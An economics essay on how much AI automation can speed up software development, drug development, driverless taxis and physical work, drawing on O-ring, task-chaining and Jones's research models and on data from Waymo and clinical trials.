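In *O-Ring Automation*, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb (2026) assume that a product's value is the quality of each task multiplied together, so one bad task lowers the value of the whole product. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a programmer whose code only partly works. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a worker has a fixed amount of time, so when machines take over some tasks, the worker spends more time on each of the others and does them better.

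Suppose a developer has eight hours to design, write, review and test a new feature. The quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and the feature's value is the product of the four qualities. Spending two hours on each task gives a value of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. A machine that writes the code with a quality of only 1.5 is still worth using, because the developer can then spend 2.67 hours on each of the other three tasks, which raises the value to 28.

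Gains can also arrive all at once. Suppose machines reach a quality of 3 on every task but cost 50 per task.

| Tasks done by machines | Value of the feature | Value minus machine costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 57 | 7 |
| 2 | 144 | 44 |
| 3 | 216 | 66 |
| 4 | 81 | −119 |

A company that automated one task would lose money and might conclude that AI is unprofitable, even though automating three would quadruple its return. Gans and Goldfarb call this bundled adoption, and AT&T's switchboards followed a similar pattern. The developer's pay can also rise, because the value of everything the machines produce now depends on one person's work. Forecasts that treat the share of a worker's tasks AI can do as the share of the job at risk will therefore overstate job losses.

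The last task is different because automating it lets the company make as many features as it can pay for, without needing a developer. In the example, a feature made entirely by machines is worse than one made with a developer who can give a whole day to one task. If machines cost 10 per task instead of 50, the machine-made feature is worth 41 after costs, against 186 for the one made with a developer's help. Five machine-made features would be worth more than the one a developer can help make in a day, if customers wanted five. Progress on the last task may therefore bring no benefit for years and then change the industry quickly.

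The order of tasks also matters. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps, in which AI can do several neighbouring steps as an unbroken chain. A company may then give AI a step that people do better, because putting a person in the middle would break the chain. In the paper's data, AI is more likely to do a step if it also does the steps next to it. In software, the chain breaks where a person reviews AI-written code before release.

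### Who checks the work

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey is much less hopeful about the worker's remaining tasks. In Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), Frey argues that AI, unlike a spreadsheet, can make errors that look right. Someone accountable for the result must therefore check it, which takes much the same expertise that AI was supposed to replace. Frey calls this burden the verification tax. Sullivan & Cromwell, a large American law firm, failed to catch invented citations in a court motion before filing it, and the opposing lawyers found them.

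Frey agrees with Gans and Goldfarb that the task left to the person limits output. In their O-ring model, each task that machines take over gives the person more time for the remaining one, but Frey argues that the amount to check grows as fast as machines can produce it. If a developer writes 50 lines an hour and can review 200, AI that writes unlimited code makes the developer four times as productive at this stage, and faster AI adds nothing more until reviewing speeds up. Frey adds that companies that stop hiring juniors because AI writes the first drafts may later lack people able to check them.

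Frey's evidence on software is METR's 2025 trial, which is out of date. The Bun rewrite shows a way around the limit set by human review. At 200 lines an hour, one person would have needed more than a year of full-time work to read the new code. Sumner finished the rewrite in 11 days, so AI must have done most of the reviewing.

Claude now reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's code before it joins the main program. Anthropic estimated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the faults behind past breakdowns of the claude.ai website. Skilled engineers had missed those faults, but the other two thirds would still have got through. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up with the code that Claude writes.

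Galiani, López and Sosa (2026), in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, found that agents eliminate almost all failures in which a statistical program stops or leaves out a result. They eliminate only about half of the silent failures, in which the program runs but gives a wrong number. An agent can run its own code and see a crash, but it may have no way of knowing that a plausible number is wrong.

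Formal verification is a stronger check than testing because a proof covers every input within stated limits, not only the inputs someone tried. A small, trusted program can check the proof. Writing proofs used to be too slow for ordinary software. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. AI that writes the proof along with the code removes most of that labour.

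Nobody has to read the code to trust such a proof, but someone has to decide what to prove. This is easy for memory errors, a common cause of crashes and break-ins, because the requirement is much the same for every program. It is harder for a billing system, where a person must first write down who should pay what, and proving that the code follows the wrong rule doesn't help. A proof may also cover only some cases, such as inputs up to a certain size. Still, a page of rules takes far less time to check than 100,000 lines of code, so formal proof could remove much of the time people spend verifying code wherever they can state exactly what they want.

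The limit then becomes deciding what to build and who takes responsibility. In *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026), the workplace consultant Brian Elliott says that AI has sped up writing code but not figuring out what to do with it. Some banks are holding back because they fear having to pay for an AI agent's mistakes, and a better reviewer does not settle who would pay.

### Has demand for software grown?

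Because code now takes less work to produce, people have made many more apps. New apps in Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, according to Demirer, Musolff and Yang. Monthly additions to Google's store for Chrome browser extensions rose from about 5,000 in 2023 to 13,000 in mid-2026. Monthly additions to Google's Android store had been falling each year, but recovered from 42,000 to about 60,000.

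Customers' use of new apps did not rise with their number. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals for Apple and Android were about the same in 2025 as in 2024, and Chrome's continued to fall. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79 to 86 percent during 2025. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps are mostly not reaching users, because they are poor or hard to find.

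Users may have benefited even though the share fell. If 14 percent of new Apple apps still got ratings from at least ten people in April 2026, that was 14,000 apps, compared with at most 10,500 a month before the boom. So more apps are probably finding an audience, though a smaller one on average. Some people may have switched from a popular app to one that suits them better, which would not increase total use. But cheaper code does not raise the limit on how much time people can spend on their phones.

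Demand from businesses may be more elastic, but app store data don't cover the software that companies buy from one another or write for themselves. Anthropic's staff now use Claude for repairs they had put off for years and for tools that nobody would have built by hand. Kwa gives less impressive examples from METR, including a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing all of a project's statistics for one check.

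Such work makes output figures hard to interpret. If AI cuts a 25-hour coding job to one hour, it makes sense for a developer to do the job even if the result is worth only one hour of ordinary work, or 4 percent of the time it would have taken by hand. Epoch AI asked AI models to estimate how long experienced engineers would have needed, without AI, to do the work of 41 main contributors to OpenAI's Codex. The share of working days with output estimated at more than 24 hours of work rose from 2 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 8 percent a year later. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the contributors would have built less, or something else.

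## Drug development and the steps that take time

A drug company often waits years to learn whether a medicine works, while a software developer can test new code within minutes. Developing a drug can cost $2.6 billion and take up to 15 years, according to Bilodeau's *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (2026). Most of that time goes on trials in people, which took a median of 10 years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026). If AI did all the earlier work instantly, a 15-year project would still take about 10 years, making it only 1.5 times as fast.

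### From target to approval

Researchers first choose a target, usually a protein that the disease depends on. Chemists then look for a molecule that binds to the target and changes what it does, and they test the best candidates in cells and animals. After three phases of human trials, the company applies for approval from a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The trial figures below come from the FDA, as given in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

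| Step | What it mainly needs | People in the trial | Duration | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | Thinking, laboratory work | | | |
| Design a molecule | Thinking, laboratory work | | | |
| Test in cells and animals | Laboratory work, elapsed time | | | |
| Phase 1 (safety and dose) | Volunteers, elapsed time | 20 to 100 | Several months | 70% |
| Phase 2 (first signs that it works) | Patients, elapsed time | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 33% |
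| Phase 3 (comparison with alternatives) | Patients, elapsed time | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25 to 30% |
| Approval | A regulator's decision | | | |

At these rates, about 16 drugs enter Phase 1, 11 enter Phase 2 and nearly 4 enter Phase 3 for each one that passes Phase 3. Revenue from the successful drugs has to cover the cost of the failures, which helps explain the $2.6 billion. Industry studies usually report a higher pass rate for Phase 3, but they also find that roughly nine in ten drugs that enter trials fail.

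Even at the top of the FDA's ranges, the three trial phases take about six and a half of the ten years, which leaves about three for the FDA's review and the gaps between trials. Finding patients is also slow. IQVIA's *Therapeutic Areas Driving Clinical Trial Growth* (2026) reports that the median enrolment time was more than 16 months in 2025, largely because of cancer trials.

### What AI has done at each step

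AI has made the most progress on the early steps, which mostly require thinking. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins and earned its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, a model for biologists, works with chemistry, proteins and genomes and can use more than 50 scientific tools and data sources, according to heise's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*.

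In November 2026 OpenAI showed that its general-purpose GPT-6 models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports laboratory evidence that the designs bound to all five targets. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) gives the test results. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins, specialized models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which to test, and 35 of the 322 tested designs (10.9 percent) bound to their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design model, reported 19 percent in a separate experiment. In a second round, the GPT-6 models rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibodies), and 128 of 182 new versions bound. When they redesigned pieces of five antibody drugs, 179 of 272 versions still bound to the target.

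To become a drug, a protein that binds its target must also reach the right tissue, last long enough there and do no serious harm. If more designs bound their targets, it would save little time, because robots can already test hundreds of designs at once.

AI has started to run some of the laboratory work as well. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a project to make proteins more cheaply without growing living cells. GPT-5 designed a batch of reactions, robots at the company Ginkgo Bioworks ran them, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next batch. Over six rounds the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the cost of making one test protein fell by 40 percent. People still had to handle the chemicals and improve the procedures.

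There are fewer results from human trials. IQVIA (2026) finds that in the latest three-year window, AI-enabled drugs from small biotech companies had a 75 percent pass rate in Phase 1. Raising the Phase 1 pass rate from 70 to 75 percent would increase the number of successful drugs by only 7 percent, while doubling the Phase 2 rate would double the number. Phase 1 mostly tests whether a molecule is safe, which depends heavily on its chemistry, while Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients. AI's strength in chemistry may therefore carry over poorly to Phase 2, and Bilodeau reports that the Phase 1 advantage might not last. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, but it did not get past an early trial.

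No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval as of October 2026. The closest is zasocitinib, Takeda's psoriasis pill, which beat Bristol Myers Squibb's Sotyktu in a Phase 3 trial (Chu, *Takeda’s zasocitinib bests Sotyktu in phase III psoriasis trial*). The FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). People dispute whether it counts as an AI drug. Nimbus, which discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and AIAIAI.FYI notes that there is no agreed standard for how much AI use qualifies a drug.

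Companies also use AI to plan and run trials and to prepare applications for approval, according to the IQVIA Institute. AI could shorten the analysis after a trial ends, but it has not yet made recruitment faster overall. The median enrolment time was longer in 2025, even though trials had slightly fewer participants and fewer rules about who could join.

Clinical development time has not fallen overall. Applied Clinical Trials (2026), citing the IQVIA Institute, puts it at 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025. These figures are a poor test of AI's effect on drug design, because a drug approved in 2025 after ten years of trials entered them around 2015. They are a better test of whether AI speeds up the running of trials, since any time saved in the past three years would already appear in them.

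### Benjamin Jones's model of research

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, asks how much AI could speed up progress in any field, from cancer drugs to software. He treats research as a set of tasks that people or machines can do:

rate of progress = k × (average over all tasks of task output^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/sigma

Here k reflects the current state of the field. Jones writes theta for r, so his main example, a theta of −1, corresponds to a sigma of 0.5. A research team divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make the fastest progress possible. The effect of AI then depends on the share of tasks it does (f), how good it is at them, and sigma.

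The evidence for sigma comes from earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor that compared the members of research teams with the results the teams achieved. Across hundreds of scientific and technical fields, sigma was always below 1, with a median of about 0.5. Those estimates are based on differences between people, so they may not hold for machines.

If machines become slightly better at the tasks they already do, progress speeds up by the size of that improvement multiplied by the machines' share of research spending. About two thirds of research spending in rich countries pays for people, which leaves at most a third for machines. A 10 percent improvement in machines then speeds up progress by about 3 percent. If machines became infinitely good at those tasks, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. But much of the non-labour budget buys buildings, materials and instruments such as microscopes,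 which smarter software does not replace. If AI accounts for half of that third, progress could be at most 1.44 times as fast.

The gains are much larger when AI takes over new tasks, because the team can move money to the remaining ones, just as freed workers moved in the earlier examples. If the team at first spreads its budget evenly over all tasks and sigma is 0.5, perfect and free AI makes progress 4 times as fast when it takes over half the tasks, and 100 times as fast when it takes over 90 percent of them.

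| Share of tasks AI does perfectly | Money stays on the same tasks | Money moves to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Jones used the first column in a talk for the San Francisco Fed's *AI in Research & Development* (2026), where he said that making researchers infinitely productive at half the tasks would only double the speed of progress. His paper allows spending to shift between tasks, and its example starts with machines that already do half the tasks for a third of the budget. If perfect AI then takes over a quarter of the remaining human tasks, progress becomes 4 times as fast. If it takes over 90 percent of them, progress becomes 225 times as fast.

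If AI cuts the cost of discovery, a company can spend the savings on running more trials at once and develop more drugs a year. Extra money does much less to shorten any one trial, because patients still have to take the drug for months or years. The large figures in the table therefore describe how many drugs a company can develop, and each drug would still arrive years after its discovery.

All these are also initial speedups. Later gains will be smaller if each advance makes the next one harder, as the evidence suggests for economic growth and computer chips.

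### Amodei's forecast

Dario Amodei took up the same question in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed asking how much being smarter helps with a task, which he called the "marginal returns to intelligence", and which other factors limit progress once intelligence is plentiful. He imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a very capable AI system each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He forecast that such AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

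Amodei accepts that cells grow at their own speed and that trials need patients. But he thinks a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drive much of biology's progress, and that better thinking would produce many more of them. He also expects very capable AI to find ways around the other limits over time.

Amodei forecasts a tenfold speedup. In Jones's model, at a sigma of 0.5, that requires AI to take over at least about half of the research tasks people now do, however capable the AI is. If AI took over 60 percent of the tasks, machines would also have to become about 100 times as productive as they are today. At 80 percent, they would have to become about 10 times as productive. Amodei's "country of geniuses" would fall short of his forecast if more than half of the work had to happen outside a computer.

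Jones also points out that researchers already have machines that are almost infinitely better than people at important tasks. Nobody can see a cell or a distant galaxy without instruments, yet microscopes did not cause explosive progress in biology, and astronomers still cannot explain dark matter. He expects AlphaFold to help with new cancer drugs but not to make their discovery ten times as fast, because so many laboratory steps come after it. Another bottleneck is that a person cured of cancer can still die of heart disease or dementia, so extending life greatly requires progress against many diseases at once.

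The microscope comparison is weaker than it looks because a microscope does one task, whereas Amodei describes AI that also chooses the question, designs the experiment and interprets the result. Jones's own model gives small gains for a machine that does one task and large gains for the kind of AI Amodei describes.

Another objection is that ideas may not be what holds the economy back. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* cites research by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who studied more than four decades of company data. They found that companies get at least as many ideas per research dollar as they used to, and that ideas still help companies grow about as much as before. Growth slowed because of trends that affect all companies, whatever their research produces. The Economic Innovation Group suggests slower spread of ideas between companies, an ageing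 population and political protection of large firms as possible causes. If that is right, a large increase in discoveries from AI would raise growth less than standard models predict. This objection matters less for medicine, where patients would quickly take up a drug that cured a common cancer.

### Could better drugs make trials shorter?

The best reply to the objections is that many trials are long because the drugs have only small effects. By a standard rule of thumb, each group in a trial needs about 16/d² patients, where d is the drug's effect divided by the normal variation between patients. Each group needs 400 patients when d is 0.2, a small effect, and 100 when d is 0.4. If enrolment takes 16 months for the weaker drug, it would take about 4 for the stronger one at the same recruitment rate.

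The Covid-19 vaccines show how fast drug development can be. Regulators authorized the first one less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. The disease was common and tens of thousands of volunteers joined the trials, so enough of them caught the virus to give a clear result within months. The vaccines also worked very well, and governments paid for factories before the results were known.

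A trial has to be large enough to test a drug's safety. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a particular side effect, doctors can be 95 percent confident that it affects fewer than 1 person in 1,000. If 100 people take it, they can rule out only rates above about 3 percent. That is not good enough for a drug that millions of healthy people would take for years, however well it works.

AI could also help by predicting which drugs will fail. If companies knew in advance which drugs would succeed, they would need to test only 1 drug in each phase for each success, instead of 16, 11 and 4. The same hospitals and patients could then test several times as many successful drugs. But no simulation can yet reliably predict how a whole patient will respond. Building one requires data on the effects of many different drugs in people, and most of that data has to come from trials. Better prediction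 would first help companies drop their worst candidates, and only later replace some of the trials.

Researchers can also measure something that changes sooner than the outcome patients care about. HIV trials track the amount of virus in the blood, which falls within weeks, instead of waiting for deaths. These surrogate measures can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such beats predicted death. A trial then found that patients on two of the drugs died more often than patients on a placebo. AI may find better surrogates in medical records, but researchers must still check each new one against the real outcome, which takes years for a slow disease.

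Regulators are also working to shorten reviews and reduce the burden on companies, according to IQVIA. Review is only a small part of the ten years, so letting companies start one phase before the previous one ends would save more time. AI could prepare the next trial's plan and paperwork in advance.

If these changes cut the work before trials from five years to one, the trials from seven to four, and the review and gaps from three to one, a drug would take 6 years instead of 15, a 2.5-fold speedup. To reach Amodei's tenfold speedup, medicine would also have to develop several times as many drugs at once. That is conceivable if far fewer of them fail, but even then the first drugs would take about six years to reach patients. Fifty years of progress in five therefore looks out of reach, but a burst of new medicines in the following decade is quite possible.

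### Mathematics without the wait

In 2026 AI settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades, whereas clinical development of drugs took longer in 2025 than in 2024. A proof is finished once a person or a computer has checked it, and it needs no patients, cells or regulators. OpenAI similarly says that people can often judge ideas in mathematics and physics without touching the physical world, while progress in biology "runs through the lab".

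Jones expects very capable AI to greatly speed up progress in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly every task is cognitive, but perhaps only modestly in drug development and particle physics. AI research also happens mostly on computers, though it needs large experiments.

Fast progress in mathematics raises living standards only after people turn theorems into better algorithms, materials or machines, then build and adopt them. Jones calls this a double bottleneck, because slow tasks hold back each field of research and slow fields then hold back the economy.

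Small speedups across many fields could still matter a great deal. If the 1.44-fold speedup applied to the whole economy and lasted, it would raise TFP growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year. After 150 years, living standards would be about 50 times today's, compared with about 15 times at the old rate.

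## Driverless taxis and physical work

Clinical trials are slow because patients' bodies take time to respond. Test drives take minutes, but driverless taxis have also spread much later than their developers expected. Google began work on self-driving cars in 2009, and in 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a Google car with no steering wheel. The project became Waymo, which opened driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix area only in October 2020. Elon Musk had promised more than a million Tesla robotaxis by that year.

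Mahan's ride showed that a car could complete one trip on suitable streets, but a taxi service has to complete millions of trips on whatever streets its customers choose. Much of the delay before 2020 therefore occurred because the technology was not ready. The years since then are a better test of how fast a working system spreads.

### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo's weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, which suggested they could pass a million by early 2026. In November 2026 Waymo was giving a little more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). It operates in 15 metropolitan areas. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) puts the fleet at about 4,000 cars and mentions a report that Waymo wants 8,000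 by the end of 2026.

The table covers Waymo's five longest-running markets. The fleet sizes and service areas are Bloomberg's estimates, as listed in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026), and the rest of the data comes from Waymo.

| Area | Cars (at least) | Service area (square miles) | Driverless miles to June 2026 | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Same, human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
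| San Francisco | 1,200 | 330 | 82 million | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 900 | 120 | 67 million | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Phoenix | 500 | 350 | 92 million | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| Austin | 300 | 150 | 21 million | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 200 | 100 | 9 million | 0.81 | 6.44 |

Over all 271 million miles, Waymo's cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and about 3 serious-injury crashes instead of 58. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, or 271 million miles about every 45 minutes.

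The comparison depends on Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate, which started from police reports, added unreported crashes, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller gap. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, which is 68 percent fewer for Waymo, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports a difference of only 35 percent in that city, while Waymo's own figure for injury crashes there is 90 percent. Different definitions of a crash probably explain some of the gap between these figures. In both analyses, Waymo still had a much lower crash rate than human drivers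 in every city reported.

### The freeway ban

Waymo's figures compare its cars with human drivers on ordinary streets and leave out freeways, where it began carrying passengers in 2025. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard", according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other cities too, for the second time in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

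After similar incidents on May 18, Waymo had kept its cars off freeways for more than two months. The fault came back within about three months of their return. Waymo also issued two safety recalls on one day in November, one before it had a fix, according to Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

Waymo's cars run the same software, so if one makes a mistake, the others would probably make it too. It is therefore reasonable to stop a whole fleet after a few incidents, even when its average record is excellent, whereas a few human drivers ignoring traffic cones would not justify banning all human drivers. Shared software also means that a successful fix reaches every car at once.

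### Which delays matter most

Rare situations have probably delayed driverless taxis the most, because they are hard to find in testing and hard to count. A little over one person dies on American roads per 100 million miles driven, so even a fleet with no deaths would need to drive about 250 million miles to show with 95 percent confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo passed that distance only in 2026. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so Waymo was able to show an advantage in those sooner.

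Waymo's remote staff still help its cars when they get stuck. They did so about once every 206 miles in the third quarter of 2026, no better than in the previous quarter, according to data that Hubbard (2026) analyzes in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. This work takes too little time to hold the service back. At 20 miles an hour, a car needs help about once every ten hours, so if each case took five minutes, one person could look after about 120 moving cars.

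The cost of vehicles slows growth but doesn't rule it out. Half a million weekly rides across 4,000 cars is about 18 rides a day per car. If a car and its sensors cost $100,000 and last five years, the vehicle costs about $3 a ride. In California each ride takes about 8 miles of driving, including empty miles, or about 25 minutes at 20 miles an hour, so a driver paid $20 an hour would cost about $8 a ride. But Waymo must buy the cars before they earn anything. Another 16,000 would cost $1.6 billion at that price, and Waymo borrowed $5 billion in September 2026.

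Each new city also needs detailed maps, and depots where staff charge and clean the cars. Waymo first drives with a specialist behind the wheel, then carries its employees, then people from a waiting list, and finally everyone. These delays are shrinking quickly. Houston and Dallas took six months, from February to August 2026, to go from the waiting list to everyone. San Diego and Tampa took six weeks, from September 1 to the date in Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Waymo also added nearly 250 square miles across five areas within one week in October (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

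Regulators can stop a driverless taxi company by suspending its permits. In 2023 a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and California suspended Cruise's permits after finding that the company had misrepresented what happened. Its owner, General Motors, gave up on the service a year later. But companies are sometimes allowed to expand faster than they do. In August 2026 California allowed Waymo to serve 18 counties, and Waymo said it would expand into them gradually.

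Liability seems to be a smaller obstacle. Without a driver to blame, the company is usually liable for its car, and a low injury rate should make the car cheap to insure. Waymo has brought in the insurer Allianz Partners to set up insurance and claims handling before it opens in London and Munich. Public distrust is also less of a barrier than polls suggest. In a 2025 survey by the motoring organization AAA, about six in ten American drivers said they were afraid to ride in a self-driving car, yet in Dallas nearly 150,000 people from the waiting list alone took rides.

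Demand may be starting to limit growth instead. Waymo drove 18 percent more miles in California in the third quarter than in the second, but gave 3 percent fewer rides, and 47.9 percent of its miles had no passenger, up from 41.1 percent. The freeway pause explains some of this, and cars preparing to enter new areas may also have contributed. Rides recovered to a record of about 357,000 a week in September, but that was only 8 percent above April's peak. If the fleet grows fivefold by the end of 2027, Waymo will probably have to lower its fares to fill the cars.

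### Automating remote work

Driving is one of the easier kinds of physical work to automate, because roads have rules and a car has to avoid touching anything, whereas nurses, plumbers and cooks handle objects and people all day. Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, found that people could do 37 percent of American jobs entirely from home. Those jobs pay 46 percent of all wages, so the other 54 percent goes to jobs that require someone to be on site for at least part of the work.

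In 2025 Matthew Barnett estimated for Epoch AI how much GDP would rise if AI automated all remote work and robots did not improve. He had the language model GPT-4o sort the tasks in a US government database of occupations and found that people could do 34 percent of the tasks remotely. The top five tasks were all remote in only 13 percent of occupations. He assumed that AI increased the supply of remote workers by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and that half of the people it displaced moved to other work.

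With these assumptions, the result depends almost entirely on sigma, the elasticity of substitution between remote and other tasks. At a sigma of 0.5, which Barnett calls pessimistic, GDP roughly doubles, which over ten years is growth of more than 7 percent a year. At a sigma of 10, which he finds more plausible, GDP rises more than tenfold. The formula gives about a 30-fold rise for a hundredfold increase in remote workers and a 300-fold rise for a thousandfold increase.

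Barnett's main evidence for a high sigma is the pandemic. About a third of American workers switched to remote work in 2020, while GDP fell by only 9.2 percent between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Many people also stopped working, which could explain most of the fall. Barnett infers that remote work replaced in-person work quite easily. As a second check, he uses published estimates of how well skilled workers substitute for unskilled ones, which suggest a sigma of up to about 4.

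The pandemic is weak evidence that remote work can substitute for physical work. The tasks that moved online were the easiest to move, and government spending propped up the economy at the same time. A teacher who switched to video calls was also doing the same job from a different place, which is little evidence of whether a million extra software engineers could make up for a shortage of nurses. Barnett acknowledges that the economic losses may have been small because so much work could already be done remotely, but he thinks this would leave more for AI to automate, so his conclusion would be much the same.

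According to a published critique of the estimate, sigma can fall as AI workers multiply. Its example is an accounting firm and a bricklaying firm that both need some remote work and some physical work. Customers switch easily between the two firms' products, but neither firm can replace physical work with remote work. At first the economy seems very flexible, because customers respond to cheap remote work by buying more accounting. After that, the accountants' own need for physical work limits output. In one version sigma starts at about 10, as in Barnett's optimistic case, and output still stops growing at 2.3 times its original level. In another version output rises 50-fold, because the accountants need very little physical work.

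The critique also questions Barnett's lower bound of 0.5 for sigma. That figure comes from a rough guess about food and other goods, whereas studies of how industries use one another's products find values close to zero. At a sigma of 0.3, which Jones and Tonetti use, his calculation gives a gain of 50 percent. Other corrections raise the gain. Weighting remote work by its 46 percent share of wages, instead of its 34 percent share of tasks, gives a 2.6-fold gain at a sigma of 0.5. For AI without better robots, a gain of 1.5 to 3 times seems most defensible, which is large by historical standards but not explosive.

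### A limit that computing cannot remove

Hans Moravec, the roboticist after whom Moravec's paradox is named, thought evolution explained why machines calculate easily but move clumsily. Animals' senses and movement have evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so they feel effortless even though they require a great deal of computation. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and people are not especially good at it.

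Whether this matters in the long run depends on what counts as a bottleneck. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies an economy in which computers can do all valuable work, given enough computing power. He defines work as a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that work or the value of a little more of it. This definition covers more than tasks that cap output. In the earlier two-task example with a sigma of 1, output is the square root of *ab*. If *a* grows forever and *b* stays at 1, output grows without limit, but so does the value of an extra unit of *b*, so *b* is a bottleneck.

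Restrepo concludes that computers eventually take over all bottleneck work, because the value of that work must at some point exceed any fixed cost of computing. People may keep some of the work that growth does not depend on, but they earn only as much as the computing power needed to replace them could produce elsewhere. As computing power grows, labour's share of income falls towards zero.

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, changes one of the model's assumptions, supposing that replacing an hour of physical work takes far more computing than replacing an hour of thinking, and that for some physical tasks no amount is enough. People then keep those tasks permanently, however valuable they become. With a sigma of 1, workers' share of income settles at the weight of physical work in production.

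That version protects wages without limiting growth much. If the two kinds of work have equal weight and computing power grows by 22 percent a year, output still grows by about 10 percent a year. With sigma below 1, output would reach a ceiling instead, and nearly all income would go to physical workers.

Bara's numerical example has computers able to take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. The second figure is far too high because of a unit error. The example starts from 10^22 operations a year, but Bara puts the world's AI computing in 2025 at 10^22 operations a second, or about 3 × 10^29 a year. At Bara's estimate of 10^21 operations per hour of physical work, replacing half of all the hours Americans work would take about 450 times the world's 2025 capacity. Capacity would reach that level in 30 years at Bara's growth rate, or in 9 years if it doubled every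 year. The example also doesn't account for the robots needed to do the work.

### Could robots remove the limit?

If AI did most cognitive work, physical work would become much more expensive. In Korinek and colleagues' most extreme scenario, wages in jobs that AI does not directly affect are 34 percent higher by 2030 than they would be without AI. Their scenarios stop in 2030 largely because they leave out advances in robotics. Higher wages would give companies a strong reason to buy robots, if robots could do the work.

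Engineers used to program a robot's movements one by one. Now a person often steers the robot through a task many times, and a model, usually already trained on text, images and video, learns from the recordings. In 2025 the startup Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, though they often made mistakes. The shortage of data is a serious constraint. One of the largest shared collections, Open X-Embodiment, contains about a million recorded robot tasks, while language models learn from trillions of words. Robots at work would produce more data, as Waymo's cars do, but customers have to find them useful first.

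Reliability is harder to reach than the demonstrations suggest. A robot that succeeds at 99 percent of steps completes a 20-step job only 82 percent of the time. To complete the job 99 percent of the time, the robot must succeed at 99.95 percent of steps.

The hardware is already fairly cheap. Unitree, a Chinese company, began selling a small humanoid robot for about $16,000 in 2024. If a more capable one cost $50,000 and worked 7,000 hours a year for three years, it would cost about $2.40 an hour before power and repairs, well below the US federal minimum wage.

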